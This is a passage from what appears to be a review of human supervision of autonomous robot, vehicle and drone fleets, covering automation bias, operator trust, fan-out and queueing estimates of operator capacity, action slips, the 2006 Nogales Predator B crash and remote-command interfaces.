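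Offering three options instead of one did not remove the harm, so a short menu of paths is unlikely to solve the problem in a fleet. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend extensive automation for gathering and analysing information, but only moderate automation for risky decisions unless the decision software is perfectly reliable. Limiting automation this way means operators lose some of the speed and accuracy that good recommendations provide, and good recommendations would be far more common in a fleet than in this experiment.

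### The evacuation robot

The experiments described so far used on-screen aids, but *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested a physical robot. The robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. When the robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participants had come in through, all 26 followed it.

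The researchers had not expected this. According to CBS News, they believe the participants saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the stress of a fire. In smaller follow-up tests, with 16 people in all, the robot made more obvious errors. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in, though some of them stayed beside the robot instead of going where it pointed.

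All 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot go wrong still followed it, but with so few people, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. Even that would be high, so the experiment's setting is a more serious weakness than its small sample. The participants were in a university building with a robot that the experimenters had supplied, and some may have suspected a drill or assumed that the researchers would not put them in danger. They also had no direct evidence that the back exit was unsafe, so following the robot there was less clearly a mistake than obeying an instruction that a perfect gauge contradicts.

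The experiment shows that people who have to act quickly sometimes follow a robot's guidance even after it has recently made one mistake. It does not give an error rate for fleet supervisors, who direct robots from a distance and are not trying to escape.

### How trust forms

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Drawing on earlier research, they give three grounds for trusting a machine: how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. People can reason from these grounds, but they also rely on the machine's reputation, its resemblance to machines they know, and their own feelings. An operator may therefore trust a new robot before seeing it do anything.

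Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that it should change as the machine's capability changes and apply to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. Calibrating trust is hard for an operator who answers help requests, because vehicles usually send them when their software is least dependable.

An operator whose trust in a robot matches its overall record can still defer to it when they should not. Suppose a robot's plans are right 99.9 percent of the time overall, but only 80 percent of the time in the cases it refers to a person, and that an operator working alone would be right in 90 percent of those cases. If each case has only two possible answers and their errors are independent, the operator is right in about 69 percent of disagreements. An operator who judged the robot by its overall record would conclude that the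 robot is right in about 99 percent of them.

Accepting some wrong advice is reasonable, though. If the robot were right in 95 percent of the referred cases, then by the same calculation it would be right in about 68 percent of disagreements. An operator who always deferred to it would sometimes approve a bad plan, but would do better than one who never deferred.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

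Lee and See argue that trust influences whether people rely on a machine but does not determine it, since workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect the decision. An operator who distrusts a robot may still accept its plan because six other robots are waiting.

In experiments, people have followed a machine's wrong recommendations even when they doubted its reliability. Virtually all the pilots in Aviation Today's account shut down an engine after a false fire message, yet they said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Students in Skitka's 1999 experiment estimated that an automated aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty)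 Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) reported that people in a laboratory home rated a faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults had little effect on whether they complied with its unusual requests.

People's stated trust in a machine sometimes predicts whether they will use it. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people choose whether to use a robot guide in a virtual maze, and the choice correlated strongly with the trust they reported (0.745). That was a single deliberate choice, whereas a fleet operator makes hundreds of quick ones, so a company that surveys its operators about trust would also need to record how often they approve plans known to be wrong.

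### Rejecting good advice after an error

In the maze experiment, unlike in the staged fire, many people declined to use the robot in the second round after it had guided them badly in the first. Reported trust also fell by about half after the bad guidance.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues studied a task closer to a fleet operator's. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with the help of an automated detector. They considered the detector trustworthy at first, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make errors. When the researchers explained why it might err, trust and reliance recovered, even when they were unwarranted. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar reaction to statistical forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). People who had seen a model make errors were less likely to use it,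 even when they had seen it outperform a human.

These results are compatible with those of the evacuation study. A person looking for a soldier in a picture can do the task alone and may notice an obvious mistake. A person in a smoke-filled corridor has little time and may doubt their own sense of direction. Lee and See's account predicts such a difference, because people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this comparison is the cause, and none used working fleet supervisors.

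Operators who reject good advice make more errors and may not notice. Suppose a robot's plans are right in 95 percent of referred cases and an operator working alone is right in 90 percent. If the operator starts to ignore the plans after one memorable failure, their error rate will be 10 percent, twice what it would be if they accepted every plan. Lee and See point out that a person who stops using a machine also stops seeing how well it performs, so the operator gets few chances to learn that the rejected plans would have worked.

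## How many robots can one person supervise before errors rise?

Complacency and automation bias can affect a person supervising a single machine. A fleet supervisor also has to divide their time between machines, and beyond some number they don't have enough time for them all.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at once. The simplest estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance, including time to understand the problem and enter a command.

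Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those 300 seconds the operator can help ten other robots for 30 seconds each. With the first robot, that makes 11. In general,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich originally proposed this formula for ground robots. It assumes that the robots are identical, do independent tasks and need help one at a time, in a regular rotation. It also assumes that the operator never pauses, since 11 interactions of 30 seconds fill the whole 330-second cycle.

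*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With a 70 percent limit, the operator in the example could supervise seven robots, which would take up 64 percent of the operator's time. An eighth would raise that to 73 percent.

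### Adding the time robots spend waiting

In practice two robots often need help at once, and one of them waits in a queue. A robot may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each interaction in the example comes with 20 seconds of waiting, fan-out drops from 11 to 300 ÷ 50 + 1 = 7.

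The correction makes sense for unnoticed problems. If the operator sits idle for 20 seconds while a robot stands still, those seconds are lost, and each interaction in effect takes 50 seconds of the operator's time. The case for adding queueing time is weaker. While robot 7 waits in the queue, the operator is busy with robot 6, and the formula already counts those seconds as robot 6's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction. But a company that used it for staffing might hire more people than it needed, unless the waits did harm, as they could for a drone low on battery.

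Their laboratory experiment suggests that unnoticed problems matter much more than queues. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones followed planned routes, and participants had to replan after unexpected events, 7 in the quieter session and 13 in the busier one. The researchers recorded lost situation awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing. Some participants left a drone circling because they forgot to have it arm and fire at its target. Others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

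This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. It made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. When the researchers included waiting in the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which planning software participants used.

One version of that software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. It reduced the other kinds of work, but fan-out was still 36 percent lower once the researchers counted waiting time.

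Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, but a participant studying the map before choosing a drone looks as inactive as one who has noticed nothing. Because everyone supervised four drones, the experiment cannot show at what number errors begin to rise.

### What happens as the number grows

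In a laboratory study, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the number of robots each person supervised. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze to fetch objects, for eight minutes at a time. Whenever a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. Participants lost any robot still in the maze when the session ended.

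Participants collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but eight brought no clear further gain. They lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The researchers therefore put the fan-out at between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Participants lost robots because they misjudged the robots' speed, underestimated how long it would take to find a city, or had too many robots at work near the end. (A person with eight robots also has more to lose, so the higher total does not prove that each robot was in greater danger.)

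Crandall and Cummings measured three things to find out which part of the work was failing. Interaction efficiency is how much the operator achieves while dealing with one robot, and how quickly. Neglect efficiency is how well a robot does when the operator ignores it. Attention allocation efficiency is how well the operator chooses which robot to help next.

Interactions were only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but participants chose the right robot to help less often as the number of robots grew. The researchers judged each choice against a simulation's estimate of which robot the participant should have helped at that moment. An audit of individual commands would not reveal this error, because each command may be good for the robot that receives it.

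Neglect time also grew much longer as the number of robots rose, partly because robots in larger teams made longer trips, and partly because people with only two robots kept adjusting their routes while people with eight let them run. Neglect time therefore depends on how busy the operator is as well as on the robot. A company that measured it in a small trial and used that figure in the fan-out formula would underestimate fan-out for a larger fleet.

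In this experiment, the simple formula's fan-out estimate rose with the number of robots participants had during measurement. It reached the observed range of four to six only with data from six or eight robots. The version with waiting time gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low. Counting queueing time twice would lower the estimates, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

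### Why published limits differ so much

People can supervise more vehicles when each one needs less of their attention. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007) summarises the result as a capacity of up to 12 missiles. In that paper, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the high number to the missiles flying and navigating themselves, so that the operator only had to manage the mission. Related laboratory work gave an estimate of five for drones attacking air defences, where the operator had more to do.

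Automating more of the work so that one person can supervise more robots can bring back automation bias. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues, who tested four, six and eight simulated combat drones per person and chose a design with four. The drones proposed attacks, and the operators became used to accepting the proposals because they were usually correct. At higher levels of automation, the operators destroyed more non-targets. An operator may keep up with eight drones only by accepting their proposals unchecked.

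In a series of simulator studies with experienced military operators, the limit depended on the task and the display. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, first had five operators monitor the technical health of several drones. With five drones and a paper checklist, operators needed five minutes to check one drone and took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. Once the screen showed all the drones together and marked abnormal readings, operators noticed most faults early, after an average of five seconds, and did as well with ten drones as with five.

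With a simpler display, the operators reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th drone arrived. The researchers concluded that one experienced person could monitor up to 15. When the display also included graphs for tracing a fault to its source, operators used them and got better at diagnosis, but they spent more time on it and so could manage only about ten drones.

Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Controlling the drones' missions was much harder than monitoring their health, and seven operators gave up before the scenarios ended.

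Porat and colleagues then tried an easier task, in which operators watched a single building and reported vehicles entering and leaving. Some operators had tools that could, for example, automatically move a camera through a list of points. The table gives the errors.

| Arrangement | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Missed suspect vehicles | Same vehicle reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
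| One person, two drones | 2% | 4% | 0.7% | 5% |
| One person, two drones, with tools | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One person, three drones, with tools | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Three people, three drones, no tools | 1% | 1% | 0% | 25% |

One person with tools missed the same share of events on average with three drones as with two, but took 3.5 minutes instead of 2 to get the mission running steadily. With four drones, operators felt lost, and some watched three video feeds or fewer. The unchanged miss rate from two drones to three would have given little warning of these problems. Each arrangement was tested with only a few people, and different people took part in the two-, three- and four-drone tests, so small differences in the table mean little.

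Even one robot can overload an operator who has two jobs. In another of these simulator studies, a slow ground robot patrolled a fence. When one person drove and another watched the fence, they missed 3 percent of obstacles and 2 percent of hazards on the fence. When one person did both jobs, those figures rose to 6 and 5 percent, and identifying a hazard took 9 seconds instead of 3. Only three people did both jobs alone, but the result suggests that workload depends on the tasks each robot brings as well as the number of robots.

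### How people cope with overload

Overloaded operators may change what they are trying to do instead of carrying on as before and making more errors. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes a laboratory experiment in which 23 people each guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. The researchers' model assumed that participants would attend to the robots in turn and guide each one to its own goal. In the most difficult surroundings, participants with less capable robots did better than the model predicted because they instead spread the robots out, sent each one only to nearby goals, and ignored the other goals.

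Neglecting some goals was a good strategy in a game where any robot could go to any goal. In a working fleet, the neglected goal might be a passenger in a stopped car. A supervisor who copes this way could keep the fleet's average performance high while a few vehicles wait a very long time, so a company that looks only at averages may not notice the overload.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo question whether companies should maximize fan-out. In their lab study, 48 novices worked alone or in pairs with 6 or 14 simulated robots, searching for bombs and, in the 14-robot task, mines. With six robots, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 active, compared with 2.19 per person in pairs. With 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander, which suggests that they had attention to spare.

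Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance and that spare capacity is worth having. Their evidence for the first claim is rather weak. In the six-robot task, people working alone found 5 bombs on average, and people in pairs found 3.56 each. The difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people did this task alone, so a real loss could easily have gone undetected. The researchers' explanation is that there were only five buildings to search, so extra effort could not achieve much. This seems plausible, and it would also apply to a fleet when there is little work. The case for spare capacity is stronger when demand can rise suddenly.

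### Swarms

Some military projects have aimed for much larger numbers. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed to let one person deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles. The system was part of a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Another team in the programme used a field trial to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

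These numbers are consistent with a fan-out of four or five. A swarm operator can give one order to a whole group and leave the details to the vehicles, so there may be no separate interaction with each vehicle to include in the formula. But we can't infer from how many vehicles a person commands whether they would notice one in trouble.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to report its colour. The researchers mainly wanted to study the effects of changing the number of drones from one clip to the next.

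Adding or removing two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with when the number stayed the same, participants were less accurate after it jumped by eight and more accurate after it fell by eight. If this carries over to control rooms, an operator who takes on a colleague's eight drones at once may miss more than an operator who has had the same total all along.

Participants' ratings of their workload did not match the changes in their accuracy. After small decreases in the number of drones, people tended to rate the work as harder than when the number had not changed, though their accuracy was about the same. After the jumps of eight, accuracy changed but this effect on the ratings disappeared. A control room that relies on asking operators how busy they feel could therefore miss drops in accuracy. The task was artificial, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that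 software could often report a failed drone automatically.

### Too little work

An operator with very little to do can also lose track of the robots. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall under high workload, because tasks compete for attention, and under low workload, because of boredom and complacency. Operators also usually fill free time with something else. In another of the 2007 experiments by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. If the robot could follow a series of waypoints by itself and gave no alert when it stopped, people took significantly longer to notice the stop than when they were steering by hand, because their attention had gone to the arithmetic. In a control room, operators might turn to a phone or a conversation instead.

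An operator who has had little to do also has to catch up when something happens. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it in their experiment because mouse movements do not show when a person comes to understand the situation.

Other operators interfere when they have spare time. In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, people supervising two robots kept changing routes that the robots could have handled themselves, and each unnecessary command is another chance for error.

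Still, these multi-robot studies provide much better evidence for overload than for underload. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones spent less time waiting unnoticed in the quieter session than in the busier one. But even the quieter session had an unexpected event about every four minutes, whereas a night supervisor might have none for hours. In the study by Porat and colleagues, two operators who shared two drones described the mission as calm to the point of boredom, but missed no more vehicles than one person doing the same job alone.

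Giving a bored operator more robots helps only if those robots need some action from the operator. Adding ten drones that almost never need intervention gives the operator ten more drones to check but very little else to do.

### Fleets that ask for help

Most of the experiments concern people who must watch their robots. In other fleets, operators only respond when a robot requests help. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, models this arrangement as a queue, with robots as customers and operators as the staff who serve them.

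Waymo's staffing figures for February 2026 show about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio does not mean that each agent watches 43 cars. The agents are also not all interchangeable, because the total includes an American team certified for more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services after a crash.

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and 70 agents, each car sends one request an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. Answering an hour's requests then takes 25 hours of work, so 25 agents are busy on average. If the request rate triples, the fleet needs 75 agents, five more than it has. The 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 9,000 arrive. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes for an answer.

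Sharing one queue among agents can greatly shorten waits. Suppose the request rate only doubles, so that agents are busy 71 percent of the time. If each agent served a fixed group of cars, the average wait would be 75 seconds, according to a standard queueing model with random arrivals and variable answering times. If all 70 agents shared one queue, the average wait would be well under a second, because an agent would nearly always be free. Gao and colleagues add that sharing a queue may not always be better, since people differ in ability and effort.

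A large shared queue also gives little warning of overload. In the example, cars wait almost no time at the normal rate or at twice that rate, but at three times the rate the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. A manager who watched only average waiting times might think the control room had plenty of capacity until shortly before it ran out.

Real queues may grow more slowly, because some requests lapse before anyone answers them. Waymo says most of its requests do. In the model by Gao and colleagues, requests can also leave the queue after a certain time. They note that a time limit on each answer could let operators handle more requests but might also raise the error rate. When a queue is growing, the obvious danger is that operators will rush and give wrong commands.

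The example also assumes that cars ask for help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo cars came to a standstill. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion in some places.

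The queue model predicts this when many cars meet the same problem at once. An average of one request per car per hour would not be a useful guide to staffing on such a day. The figure of 7,000 counts successful crossings, so it does not show how many cars asked for help or how long they waited. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests without adding agents, but it is safe only if the human checks it removes were unnecessary.

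### Legal limits

Some regulators have set a maximum number of vehicles per person. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for small commercial drones allows a remote pilot to fly only one at a time, unless the agency grants a waiver. In trial guidelines from December 2023, China's transport ministry required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.

A fixed ratio is easy to inspect but is a crude measure of workload. If each of three vehicles needs 40 seconds of help after every 60 seconds of running, fan-out is 2.5, and one person cannot keep up with all three. In the example above, 43 robotaxis that each send one 30-second request an hour would take up only 36 percent of an agent's time. In fleets whose vehicles ask for help, a limit on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer would track the risk more closely. It would not protect against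 a vehicle that fails to ask, and regulators would need companies to report waiting times for their worst days as well as their average days.

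## How do slips happen under time pressure?

A growing queue gives operators a reason to hurry, and people who hurry are more prone to slips, such as stopping the wrong robot when they knew which one to stop.

Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) sorts slips by what goes wrong between forming an intention and carrying it out. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) explains why skilled people make them. Both works draw largely on everyday errors and accidents, and neither covers robot fleets.

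In Reason's account, a practised action runs mostly without attention, but a person needs to check what they are doing where the intended sequence departs from a more familiar one. If they are not paying attention then, they continue with the familiar sequence. Experience therefore gives little protection against this kind of error, and may even make it more likely, since a novice has not yet formed the habit. Time pressure makes these slips more likely because it shortens or removes the check.

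### Four mechanisms

A capture error, as Norman called it, happens when a habit takes over from an intention. For example, a warehouse supervisor might clear faults all day by pressing "clear" and then "resume". Then a fault occurs while a technician is standing in the aisle. The supervisor means to clear it and leave the robot stopped, but presses "resume" out of habit.

People also confuse similar targets. If two delivery robots are waiting at neighbouring crossings and their cameras show much the same kerb and traffic light, an operator who means to move "the one at the lights" may send the wrong one, because that description fits both. Norman attributed such errors to a mental description too vague to pick out one object. Showing a robot's number on the screen helps only if the operator is thinking of the robot by its number.

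An interruption can make an operator forget an intended action. Suppose a mine dispatcher holds a truck at a junction to let another vehicle pass, meaning to release it a minute later. Then a second truck reports a flat tyre. Afterwards, nothing on the screen reminds the dispatcher of the first truck, which is still waiting as instructed. Reason called this a lapse. Even very short interruptions can cause such errors. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people repeat a fixed sequence of short steps on a computer. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step.

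Finally, an operator can misread the mode. On some touch screens, a tap moves the map in one mode and sets the robot's destination in another. An operator who taps a junction to look at it while the screen is still in command mode sends the robot there.

Designers try to prevent mode errors by always displaying the mode. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a tablet design for remote operators, with a status bar that shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. The display in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) has a green tint while the vehicle drives itself and a blue one when it needs a person. Both teams tested usability, so their studies do not show how many mode errors such cues prevent.

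A person often notices a slip soon after making it, because the result does not match what they intended. Someone who misjudges a scene sees no such mismatch, since the robot does what they wanted. A fleet operator who slips may miss the mismatch if they have turned to another robot before the result appears.

### Speed and accuracy

Operators need time to take in evidence before they judge a scene, and under pressure they stop sooner. Wayne Wickelgren's review of laboratory work, *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics* (1977), describes how accuracy usually changes with time. People with almost no time do no better than chance. As they get more time, their accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off. Operators with ample time can therefore give up some of it with almost no loss of accuracy, but once they are rushing, each further second saved makes them much less accurate.

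Whether hurrying saves time depends on how long errors take to correct. Suppose an operator can answer a request in 10 seconds and be wrong 4 percent of the time, or take 20 seconds and be wrong 1 percent of the time. If each wrong answer takes five minutes to correct, the two speeds require about the same amount of work, an average of 22 and 23 seconds per request. If it takes half an hour, the quick answers average 82 seconds and the slow ones 38.

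As with checking, the company bears most of this loss rather than the operator, so operators are likely to hurry more than is good for the fleet. Hurrying also removes the pause after a command when they might notice a slip and cancel it.

### Switching between machines

People are slower and less accurate just after they change tasks. Rogers and Monsell showed this in a laboratory study, *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), in which people alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits. They did worse on the first item after each switch, even though they knew it was coming. Extra time to prepare made the drop in performance smaller but did not remove it.

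Those delays were fractions of a second. An operator who switches to another robot usually loses more time, because they also have to work out where it is, what it was doing and what it needs. Suppose this takes 5 seconds each time, and two robots each need 30 seconds of work. If the operator finishes robot A before starting on robot B, the robots are done after 35 and 70 seconds. If the operator alternates every 10 seconds, they are done after 75 and 90 seconds. Both robots wait longer when the operator alternates, even though alternating may look more diligent.

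Operators sometimes have to switch between robots in the middle of a job. One robot may need an instruction, drive for a while and then need another, and the operator cannot leave a second robot standing in the meantime. The number of separate instructions per job then determines how often the operator has to switch. The first command after a switch also seems the most likely to have a wrong target or a mode error, because the previous robot is still fresh in the operator's mind.

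### The Nogales crash

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. No one was injured. Because the accident involved one pilot and one aircraft, it can show how this kind of error develops, but not how often it occurs or how it changes when one person supervises several drones.

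The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever" with three positions, but the lever's function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Opens the camera's iris |
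| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris (the usual setting) |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

According to the *Brief of Accident* (2007) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot's console froze shortly after he took over at 3:00 for his second turn of the night. A technician advised him to move control to the camera console. The pilot checked the first two of the five settings on the transfer checklist, that the stability system was on and the ignition was ready. He missed the third, which is to match the condition lever to its position on the old console. He had not opened the checklist, and he later said that he had been in a "hurry". The lever on the camera console was still in the middle, so when control moved across at 3:32:57, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

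An engine failure warning appeared on a screen four seconds later. But the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician heard it and thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, he said the second console had frozen as well.

So they cut the radio link on purpose. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a programmed route until they restored contact. Without engine power, it sank until the terrain blocked the signal, and nobody could regain contact. An instructor whom the pilot had telephoned then came in, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions.

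This was an unusual mode error because the pilot never moved the lever the wrong way. Its setting was right for the camera but became wrong at the moment of transfer. The pilot also omitted a step, though it is harder to say whether he forgot it or had never properly learned it. He had flown the earlier Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, for 519 hours. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B and, according to his training record, had not completed the exercises on handing over control. He may have been hurrying and relying on an older habit, or he may not have known about the lever.

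The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who had to be present for him to be allowed to fly this aircraft. It listed the repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the agency as further factors. That formal statement omits the lever's double function, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, treats it as a hazard that can stop the engine whenever someone departs from the procedure.

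In its letter, the NTSB also criticised the displays. The main display on the pilot's console showed engine readings that turned red when they fell too low, but the camera console did not normally show them. Another screen showed the engine warning among several other highlighted faults, in no order of urgency. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who had quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine. It asked the agency to make accidental shutdowns impossible and to have the system show serious faults distinctly and in order of urgency.

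One proposed design change would block a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. This seems better than telling pilots to use the checklist, because it would still work when a pilot forgets the checklist. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge whether the change was effective.

Before the crash, in July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after its crew switched operating positions, and the crew restarted it. Two such events make it hard to blame the crash on one careless pilot, but we cannot calculate an error rate from them because we do not know how many transfers went well. A log in the control station recorded 16 console failures since December 2005, but the number of transfers may differ because a crew can deal with a frozen console in other ways, such as restarting it.

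### An estimate by HEART

Engineers who lack a measured error rate sometimes calculate one. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams devised in the 1980s, starts with a nominal error probability for a general type of task. The analyst then increases it for each condition that makes errors more likely. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how strongly the condition applies, from 0 to 1. For one condition,

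error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × strength + 1].

Suppose an operator is sending routine commands to delivery robots during a surge of requests. HEART gives a routine, well-practised, quick task a nominal probability of 0.02. Its multiplier for a shortage of time is 11. If the analyst judges that the shortage applies at 40 percent of full strength, the estimate is

0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.10.

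The operator would thus make an error in one command out of ten, compared with one in 50 without the time pressure.

The nominal value and the multiplier are generalised from studies of people doing other work, not from observations of robot operators, and the 40 percent is a judgement. Choosing 20 percent would give 0.06, and choosing 60 percent would give 0.14. Adding a second condition changes the result even more. HEART's multiplier for an unfamiliar situation is 17, and applying it at only 10 percent strength would raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.26.

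The method is more useful for comparing two arrangements. If extra staff reduced the time pressure from 40 to 20 percent, the estimated error probability would fall by two fifths, whatever the nominal value. The comparison still depends on the multiplier being right for robot operators.

A company could test the estimate against its own records. At an error rate of 0.10, an operator who sends 200 hurried commands should make about 20 errors. Some would show up in the log, for instance when an operator cancels a command after two seconds and sends it to a different robot.

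### Ways of giving commands

An operator can steer a robot directly, draw its path, place a series of waypoints, or choose from paths or manoeuvres the software offers. These methods require different numbers of actions, and the operator can make a slip in each action.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding cars remotely in a laboratory study. Twenty-three young adults with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars through motorway road works by drawing paths with the mouse, placing waypoints, or choosing from up to three suggested paths. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through.

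Participants left the most requests unresolved when they drew paths, and the gap between the methods widened sharply with four cars. They also left stopped cars waiting longest when drawing and shortest when choosing. The table shows the other main results, averaged over one to four cars. Lane deviation measures how far the cars strayed from the lane's center. One score totals this deviation over the duration of the requests, and the other adjusts for the distance the cars covered.

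| Method | Fewest inputs per request, without zooming out | Lane deviation over time | Lane deviation over distance | Reported workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path | 10 | 570 | 130 | 9.7 |
| Waypoints | 7 | 471 | 132 | 8.0 |
| Chosen path | 3 | 290 | 96 | 6.1 |

Drawn paths score worse than waypoints over time but about the same over distance, which suggests that drawing was mainly slower and did not produce worse routes. The number of inputs helps explain why. Four cars with drawn paths need at least 40 inputs in 120 seconds, or one every 3 seconds, unless the operator zooms out to draw longer stretches. With chosen paths they need 12, or one every 10 seconds, which leaves far more time to look at each car.

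The low deviation of chosen paths is less impressive than it looks, because the software's forward paths followed the lanes and anyone who picked one would score well. Leaving the middle of a lane also isn't necessarily an error at road works. More importantly, the suggestions always included at least one good path, so the experiment could not show how often people accept a bad one, which is the main danger of having operators choose from a machine's suggestions. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend chosen paths as the default, with waypoints when no suggestion is suitable.

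*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026) measured times and errors for direct control of a robot arm rather than a vehicle. In this laboratory study, 20 people in Bristol operated an arm in Genoa that wiped a surface, as a worker might when testing for radioactive contamination. The median time was 5.38 minutes with a joystick and 2.50 minutes with a touch screen that made the arm follow the operator's finger.

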